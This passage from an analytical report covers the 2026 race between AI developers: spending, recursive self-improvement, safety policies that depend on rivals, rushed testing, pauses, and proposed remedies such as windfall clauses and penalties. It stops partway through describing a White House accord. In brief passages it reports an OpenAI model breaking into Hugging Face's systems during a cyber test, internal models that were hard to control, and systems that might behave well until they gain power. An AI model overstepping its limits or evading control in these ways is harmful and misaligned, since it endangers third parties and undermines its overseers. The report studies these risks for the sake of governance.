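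*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the end of June Anthropic held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, in what *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the largest stock-market listing ever. Much of Anthropic's money goes into the next model. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, about four times what it cost to serve its customers.

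Investors haven't abandoned the others, though, as OpenAI's own planned listing shows. Companies also can't quickly turn money into processors. Anthropic had to buy compute on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals, and it blamed them for most of a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Google develops rival models but is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of compute, so it earns something when Anthropic does well. Researchers who change employers take ideas with them, which probably helps trailing companies, but there is less evidence about staff than about money.

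Investment may raise the stakes more than it determines which company wins. By November, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams estimates that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its spending on compute.

Commitments like these can make second place worth much less. Suppose the leader earns 60, the second company earns 40, and each owes 35 to its suppliers. The leader keeps 25 and the second company keeps 5. After a disaster, neither earns anything, and the owners of both lose their whole stake but no more. The debts reduce the value of second place from two-thirds of first place to a fifth. In the earlier example of careful and hasty work, a developer that was behind did better by being careful only if second place was worth more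 than about 57% of first. The debts move the second company from above that threshold to below it, even though its sales are the same.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The strongest reason to expect a winner-take-all race is that AI may come to do most of the work of improving AI. A company with better AI would then improve it faster, and its lead would grow.

Faster progress widens the gap between what the leader's AI and its rival's can do, even though it doesn't by itself lengthen the lead in time. If two companies follow the same path and one started two months earlier, it stays two months ahead however fast they both move. Suppose the amount of useful research a company's AI can do doubles every year. With a two-month lead, the leader's AI can do 12% more than its rival's. If the amount doubles every month, the leader's AI can do four times as much, and if it doubles every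 week, about 400 times as much.

A lead as short as today's two months could therefore become decisive if the leader used it to do something its rival couldn't undo, such as buying up the available processors. Otherwise the rival would reach the same point two months later, or perhaps sooner if the leader released its models and the rival distilled them. A leader that kept its models to itself would give up the revenue from releasing them. AI also can't speed up every part of research. Researchers may still have to wait weeks for processors to run an experiment that AI wrote in minutes. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's success depends on access to compute.

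AI's share of AI development work is already rising quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which says that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

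If Claude's 26% share of the work took no time and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only about 35% faster. At a share of 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, so the effect so far is a poor guide to what it might become.

*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus in November to add that its next models may reach the threshold for explosive AI-driven progress in its safety policy. Anthropic has judged that no current model crosses the threshold. It also wrote that its models could improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them, and that it has been slow in the past to notice large increases in its research speed. Most models of AI races assume that a developer knows at least its own capability, but a company that notices its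 own acceleration late may not know how far ahead it is or how far its safety work has fallen behind.

Sceptics quoted by 凤凰网 answer that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that the promise of self-improving AI helps sell shares. Anthropic also told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude develop frontier models without effective human oversight, which would limit the acceleration if the company sticks to that plan.

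### A smaller prize but a closer rival

When rivals catch up quickly, first place is worth less, which should make developers more careful. But those rivals are also close behind, so a cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, and enmity also represents the size of the prize. The two effects can therefore cancel exactly, if the gap and the prize shrink in the same proportion.

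Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, so that the leader's safety level is 25%. Now suppose copying halves the gap. The safety level stays at 25% if enmity also halves, drops to 17% if enmity falls only to 0.6, and rises to 50% if enmity falls to 0.2.

The nearest rival is the one that matters here. Open-weight models are months behind and mainly limit what the leaders can charge, but the leaders are often only weeks apart. Enmity may not have fallen to match this small gap, because easier copying reduces the value of being ahead this year but does little to reduce the value of being first to automate AI research. Heavy spending commitments also raise enmity. On this model, today's short leads should therefore be bad for safety.

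Another assumption of the model is that even the smallest lead wins the race, which is plainly false for sales. Anthropic and OpenAI have passed each other repeatedly, and both are still growing. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that a close race does much less harm when a small lead barely changes the odds of winning. The danger is greater if developers think they are approaching a point beyond which nobody can catch up.

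### The prize that developers believe in

A company could doubt that a lead in AI will be permanent and still race as though it would be, because a small chance of an enormous prize can make up most of the value it expects from winning. Suppose that an ordinary lead is worth 20 and a permanent one 1,000. A company that sees a 10% chance of the lead becoming permanent would value first place at 118, about six times the value of an ordinary lead. Even a 1% chance would raise the value by half, to about 30.

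Anthropic has described a winner-take-all prize to investors for years. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, it predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Events since then give this prediction little support, although the later cycles have barely begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a similar bet. On this reading, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without this.

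Other leaders have put more emphasis on the danger of falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. President Trump has written, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Mills quotes this as a reason not to expect the government to slow the companies down.

A developer can believe that AI offers a large prize and also poses a large danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so it is hard to explain the company's speed by saying he thinks the danger is negligible. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors.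 Anthropic has told investors that the race would be won or lost at that same point.

AI companies can benefit from making such statements even if they don't believe them. Talk of an enormous prize attracts investors, and talk of danger may lead to rules that hurt competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American companies are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Spending is stronger evidence of what companies believe, and Anthropic's spending commitments make sense only if it expects to earn far more than it does now. They don't show that it expects to be the only winner, since a market that grew fast enough could repay several companies.

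## Have real developers changed their safety work because of rivals?

At least one developer says it has. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training models too capable for its safety measures, citing competition as one reason. People familiar with OpenAI's testing have described safety tests being rushed to meet a launch date, though OpenAI denies cutting corners. But in the second half of 2026, both companies slowed part of their training while they were nearly tied, which the simplest models of AI races don't predict.

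It is hard to prove that a rival caused any one decision, because nobody can see what the same company would have done without competitors. A company that tests a model for less time may be hurrying to beat a rival, but it may also want revenue sooner, have found a faster way to test, or think the model is harmless. The best evidence is an admission by the company, although managers can also blame competitors for something they wanted to do anyway. Accounts by staff are weaker evidence, and the timing of a decision alone is weaker still.

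### What the written safety policies allow

The leading developers publish policies that describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each let those safeguards depend partly on what other companies do.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework included a clause saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In a later document on its legal obligations, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation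 of its approach to the most serious risks.

"More protective" presumably means more protective than the rival's safeguards. On that reading, the clause could permit one large cut, but it can't lead two companies to keep undercutting each other. If OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61%. A rival with the same clause couldn't then use it to drop further, because its safeguards would have to stay stronger than OpenAI's.

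The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose attackers can choose between two equally capable models, one that blocks 90% of attacks and one that blocks 20%. They will use the second, and 80% of their attacks will succeed. If the careful developer also lowers its blocking rate to 20%, 80% of attacks will still succeed, so its adjustment hasn't increased the overall risk. If both developers blocked 90%, only 10% of attacks would succeed. As in a stag hunt, the careful developer's effort reduces the risk only if the other developer makes the same effort.

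The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company take other public models into account when it decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by releasing its own "likely low". It can also accept its protection against model theft if that protection matches what others apply to similar models. Google used to warn that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar. In the overview, it now says only that some safeguards work much better if the whole industry uses them.

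When Google decides what safeguards a release needs, it considers rivals' models only for misuse risks. When a model could automate AI research or might act against its developer's wishes, Google looks at how that model behaves and how well Google's own safeguards work. This distinction makes sense because a criminal blocked by one model's safeguards can switch to a model with weaker ones, while a model that misbehaves by itself does damage regardless of what other companies have released.

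Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. In the July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

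It makes three narrower promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
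- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay as long as that takes.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford too, it will try hard to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise about what it will do when leading closely resembles the public-information case of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader takes every precaution only when it is far ahead. Because the lead changes so often, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close. Its promise to match careful competitors is a form of conditional restraint, but one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also keeps the option to pause in other circumstances and writes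 that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Reports differ on whether the two promises about highly capable models already apply. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic said its next models may reach the threshold. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, wrote on 30 November that the company had said weeks earlier that it meets the threshold.

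### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic told Business Insider that the February change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. This is the strongest evidence that rivalry has changed a developer's safety policy, because the company gave the reason itself even though it is unflattering for a firm that promotes itself as cautious.

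According to Anthropic's policy, if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. In the models, too, a developer's best choice depends on its beliefs about the other developer.

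A company can weaken a promise without doing less safety work. The February revision also introduced public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which the company now publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Nine months after the revision, Anthropic delayed a training run even though it no longer had a general duty to pause.

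### Tests cut short before a launch

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and that safety staff had felt pressed to hurry. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google's news, though that motive better explains why it set the deadline than why it kept to it once testing ran late.

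In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Both could be right, because automation saves time but might still miss a capability that took people two months to find. The sources were anonymous, and only OpenAI has a full record of what it tested and why it stopped.

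Fortune reported that the framework OpenAI revised that month also no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Chatbots can be highly persuasive, but persuasion isn't always harmful, so OpenAI may simply have decided that other dangers mattered more.

OpenAI said it hid the reasoning of its o1 model partly for competitive advantage. That decision made safety testing harder for outsiders, although it did not affect OpenAI's own tests.

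Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to about August 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there, names two safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). One is the promise to pause. The other is a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't store what a business customer sends to its models. Anthropic later reversed that decision. Stored records help a company find misuse after the fact, but businesses with confidential data may prefer a supplier that keeps none. Customers alone could therefore have forced the reversal, although their threat to leave carries weight only if they have good rival products to move to.

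### Two companies slow down

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its development. During an internal cybersecurity test in July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident caught OpenAI's officials off guard, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Tests had also indicated that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyberattack abilities, a level that requires stricter internal security under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

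OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again in September.

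OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it announced the August pause. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Some shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up. This gave the company a strong motive to hurry, but it still held back its largest training run.

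But the pause doesn't show that OpenAI would have slowed down without a public failure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Some online commenters suspected that the pause was marketing or a way to explain a training run that was going badly. 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell a pause for safety from one caused by a bad training run.

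By early September, Anthropic had temporarily changed its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

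The only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic committed to on its own was giving outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees. Limits on the pace of progress would need other companies to join in, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. Giving evaluators access does little to weaken a company's position in the race, whereas slowing down alone could weaken it a good deal, so the plan requires the least of Anthropic where acting alone would hurt its position most.

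Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing their companies to do more on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the departing researcher's view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of both companies doubted that their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests, could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. An unreleased model can also help build its successor, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily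 slow the race.

### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law to govern the pace of AI and described what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. The announcement stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and Constantin reports that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

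Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leaders. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to improve future ones.

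Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Compared with the seven weeks for which a typical model tops the Epoch Capabilities Index, he has a point. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would do little to postpone danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compared it with the waiting periods:

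| Measure | Median effect in the project's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | AI research becomes fully automated 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work 4 weeks later |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later |

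The delay affects one training run while other research continues, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Even so, a company can give up a good part of its lead and give the world only a few extra days. That time may still be useful if Anthropic makes the next model harder to steal or better behaved, but an estimate of arrival dates doesn't measure this benefit.

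It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). If investors had expected a six-week delay to lose the company the race, the price should have fallen. They may have thought the delay trivial, or hoped that Congress would adopt rules that suit Anthropic, but a single day's price is weak evidence of either.

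A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could tell Anthropic's pause from a normal gap between training runs, when a company works on the models it has just pretrained. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. A third thought OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI by waiting, and its restraint fits the models of AI races in which a firm slows down more readily when its rival does. Google showed less sign of slowing. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

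### Do developers that are behind do less?

Companies that trail their rivals seem to be less careful about safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, got a D or lower. The grades are a year old and depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that does safety work without disclosing it scores badly.

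Company size doesn't explain this ranking, since Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic and scored much worse. Country explains it somewhat better. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's February revision, lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks, and none is Chinese. But the list includes xAI and Meta, which got low grades, and smaller developers such as Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, which have never led the field. The Chinese companies were also behind the American leaders, so their low grades can't show whether country or position in the race matters more.

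Looking at a single company over time avoids some of these problems. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, which included a promise to pause, OpenAI's GPT-4 was in first place and stayed there until February 2024. Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026, when it was at or near the front. If being behind made a company less careful, these events should have happened in the opposite order. Anthropic's founders may have been unusually concerned about the danger from the start. Or a promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability may have required little sacrifice in 2023, when that level was far away.

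OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue when it paused in August, though not clearly in capability. Neither case resembles a company so far behind that it could win only by gambling. Meta and xAI may be closer to that position, but their low grades could have other causes, such as leaders who think the danger is exaggerated.

Spending would be a better measure than grades, but companies don't publish figures that allow a fair comparison. OpenAI has given an unusually specific estimate for its new monitoring, which, according to 刘, uses extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. This is a real expense for safety, but the 20% applies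 to only part of OpenAI's computing, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of its budget on safety. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is also hard to judge without knowing how many people did such work before.

### Must a careful developer stay in front?

Anthropic was founded on the argument that careful people should build advanced AI because others will build it anyway. Amodei adds that a leading company can push its rivals to act more responsibly, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

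Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, despite many mistakes, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put illustrative numbers on the reasoning. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic rushes and wins the race, and 60% if anyone else wins. If staying in the race gives Anthropic a 40% chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 68%, compared with 60% if it drops out. If Anthropic's example also raises the chance for the others from 60% to 65%, the overall chance rises to 71%.

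In the simpler version, the gain from Anthropic staying in the race disappears if its presence speeds everyone up enough to lower every company's chance of a good outcome by eight percentage points or more. The gain also depends on how much better Anthropic is than the others. If its own chance of a good outcome is 65% instead of 80%, staying in adds only two points, which a slight acceleration would cancel. Tan's "saviour premium" has the same weakness, because each developer can believe it is the safer one.

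Zarkesh disputes both numbers. In a letter dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has significantly sped up the race: it has pushed the frontier forward itself, Chinese developers have learned from its models by distillation, and its progress has pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI. Anthropic's strategy has also shifted. At first the company wasn't sure it should do capability research at all, then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

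The more unusual argument in the letter is that if Anthropic justifies its speed by distrust of its competitors, it has a reason to keep distrusting them, because a kinder view would make its speed harder to defend. Zarkesh thinks this also affects individuals, who find it painful to consider that their work might do harm, and admits to not having seen the full extent of it before leaving. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its published safety research, its outside evaluators and the training delay.

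This is one former employee's judgement, informed by hundreds of conversations in the industry, and it gives no way to measure how much slower the others would have gone without Anthropic. Amodei's evidence also doesn't show what other developers would have done without Anthropic. Eleven developers besides Anthropic published safety policies, as a race to the top would predict, but many of them had also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would. Companies can copy weaker commitments too, and all three leading companies now take rivals' safeguards into account in their policies.

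Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can also raise standards from second place, or from a tie for first. Amodei himself says the effect is weaker from those positions but doesn't vanish. Anthropic published its first policy while it was behind, which supports them both. Mowshowitz also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so pulling everyone up to them doesn't justify the extra speed.

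For Zarkesh, the next test is how Anthropic responds to OpenAI's recent disclosures. In November, OpenAI published how well its base models predict unseen text, a closely guarded figure that could serve as a shared measure of progress. It had no assurance that others would follow. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch" but accepts that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that favors it, and that the figure only roughly indicates how much harm a model could do. Anthropic could therefore find good reasons to reject this measure or almost any alternative, and Zarkesh doubts that even Anthropic could separate those reasons from its wish to stay ahead.

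## What would change the incentives?

A developer's temptation to cut safety depends on what it gains by winning, what it would lose in a disaster, and whether its rivals would hold back too. In the models, a rule that slows every developer at once lowers the danger most, but somebody has to enforce it. Sharing the prize can also help, though it favours the developer that is behind, and so can charging developers for disasters, which tends to favour the leader. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes none of these measures.

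### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away much of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues added it to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* to see whether it would also make a race safer.

In that model, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e is enmity, so the prize is e. Suppose the winner now gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. Let h measure how developers feel about the donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. After a safe win, the payoffs are:

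- winner: 1 − τh
- loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − h)

The difference between them is (1 − τ)e, so a promise to give away half the profits halves the prize.

In the earlier case, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25, which gives a safety level of 50%. If h is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% of the profits is just enough to make the leader fully safe. The leader gives up a quarter of the value of winning but no longer risks a disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The trailing developer's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.56. In this model, every developer that is behind gains from a clause whenever the leader does.

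A leader that is far ahead doesn't gain from the clause, because it would have been fully safe anyway. The clause is most attractive when the race is dangerous and nobody yet knows who will lead. With two developers, enmity 1 and µ = 2, the race is worth 0.29 to each, and both would agree to give up all their profits if h were below 0.71. With five developers, the race is worth about 0.07 to each, and the limit on h rises to 0.93.

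A developer might prefer to stay out while its rivals sign. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only once everyone has signed. Making the winner pay is harder, since a company with that much money might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They argue that developers will rarely want to leave a clause they signed early once they learn their position in the race.

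Their formulas give less reason for confidence in a pledge of all profits. If h is 0.4, the pledge leaves the leader with a payoff of 0.6, so a leader that would have been more than 60% safe without the clause would prefer not to be bound by it. In their main example, with two developers, enmity 0.5 and µ = 2, this is true in 72% of races.

The model also takes each developer's capability as given, but a company that promised away all its profits could hardly raise money to build anything. A clause that covers only extraordinary profits avoids this problem. Investors might accept it because they think such profits are unlikely, but the race for ordinary profits would continue.

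*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a prize shared with the rival. Tan's players disregard the size of a disaster because they expect the other to deploy anyway. To make them wait until deployment is worthwhile for both together, the second player's share has to reach

(1 − s)D / (I + 2(1 − s)D),

where s is the chance that the system is safe, D is each player's loss in a disaster and I is the cost of deploying. With the earlier values of 80%, 100 and 10, the share is 40%. If D is 1,000, it is 49%. It never exceeds half, because at an equal split nobody would gain by paying to go first.

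If the potential disaster is severe, the winner would therefore have to give its rival almost as much as it kept. A trailing developer would accept this, but a leader that expects to win would not, unless it greatly feared the race. A large second prize can also keep a weak developer in a race it would otherwise leave.

### Charging the developer for a disaster

A penalty on the developer that deploys an unsafe system works differently from the disaster itself, because the developer escapes the penalty if its rival goes first. With a penalty P and no share for the second player, deploying first beats coming second in Tan's model only if a safe system is worth more than

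(I + (1 − s)P) / s.

With the same values as before, that threshold is 12.5 without a penalty, 25 with a penalty of 50 and 62.5 with a penalty of 200. At 62.5, the two players' combined expected payoff is no longer negative. The penalty that achieves this is always 2D, twice what one player loses in a disaster.

Ordinary liability makes a company pay only for the harm it does to others, which here would be D. That isn't enough, because the developer's own loss doesn't deter it if it expects its rival to run the same risk. The penalty has to cover both losses, plus any damage to the public.

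Nobody can collect money from a developer after an existential disaster, so Tan proposes that the developer deposit it beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

No company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan accepts. But the formula assumes that the developer loses its deposit only if the system proves unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always forfeits the deposit, a deposit of 2(1 − s)D deters just as well. In the example, this reduces the deposit from 200 to 40. For a disaster that could end humanity, no company could deposit even this smaller amount. The scheme also depends on the certifier, because a developer that obtains a certificate for a dangerous system keeps its deposit.

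Tan argues that smaller deposits would still help. They would deter survivable failures, and they would also reduce existential ones, because the same flaws could cause both. This is reasonable to the extent that the causes are the same, but a test that catches ordinary failures might miss a system that behaves well until it has the power to do serious harm.

### Who would accept which remedy?

In the earlier example of careful and hasty work, these remedies affect the two developers differently. The developers compete for a prize of 100. The leader is careful, the trailing developer is hasty, and the risk of disaster is 10.4%. Each remedy in the table is just large enough to make the trailing developer careful too, which cuts the risk to 2%. The winner pays the penalty if its system causes a disaster.

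| Remedy | Leader's expected payoff | Trailing developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 21.0 |
| Penalty of 128 | 85.9 | 9.5 |
| Winner gives the loser 37% of the prize | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Penalty of 58, and winner gives the loser 20% | 71.5 | 25.4 |

The penalty takes away the trailing developer's best chance of winning, so that developer would refuse it unless a government imposed it. The developer might also be unable to pay, since the penalty of 128 is more than the whole prize. Sharing alone makes the trailing developer much better off at the leader's expense.

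Both developers would accept combining the two remedies, because avoiding the disaster raises their combined payoff from 89.6 to about 97 and a modest transfer is enough to give each of them part of the gain. Tan recommends the combination because a penalty alone leaves the reward for winning intact, and a developer might be willing to lose its deposit in exchange for complete dominance.

### One careful lab or a rule for all

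A developer could also slow down and hope that others follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much this would achieve. In its model, three racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, which carries a 75% risk of disaster. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and lets the other two respond.

| Share of compute that the careful lab spends on capability research | Its rivals' response | Risk if only this lab holds back | Risk if a common rule binds all three |
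|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A limit adopted by one lab alone achieves between 27% and 30% of what it would achieve as a common rule. The lab's rivals slow down a little because, with one competitor nearly out of the race, each of them is more likely to win and so has more to lose in a disaster. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of a lab's business, rivals would instead react to slight restraint by speeding up.

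Gan's formulas also show why no lab wants to go first. If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its chance of winning falls from a third to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while its rivals' payoffs roughly double. If a rule held all three labs to that level, each payoff would more than triple, so every lab would support the rule. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold, because each could still improve its odds by secretly speeding up.

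The labs in Gan's model start in equal positions, but if one developer is ahead, the kind of rule matters. Delaying everyone by the same number of months preserves the leader's head start, so the trailing developer benefits from the lower risk but gets no better chance of winning. Stopping everyone at a certain level of capability until safety catches up lets the trailing developer close the gap, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. A trailing developer therefore has more reason to accept a capability limit, while a leader has more reason to prefer a uniform delay. A developer that can win only by gambling might refuse both.

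### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text made self-regulation the government's answer to a series of alarming AI safety failures, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

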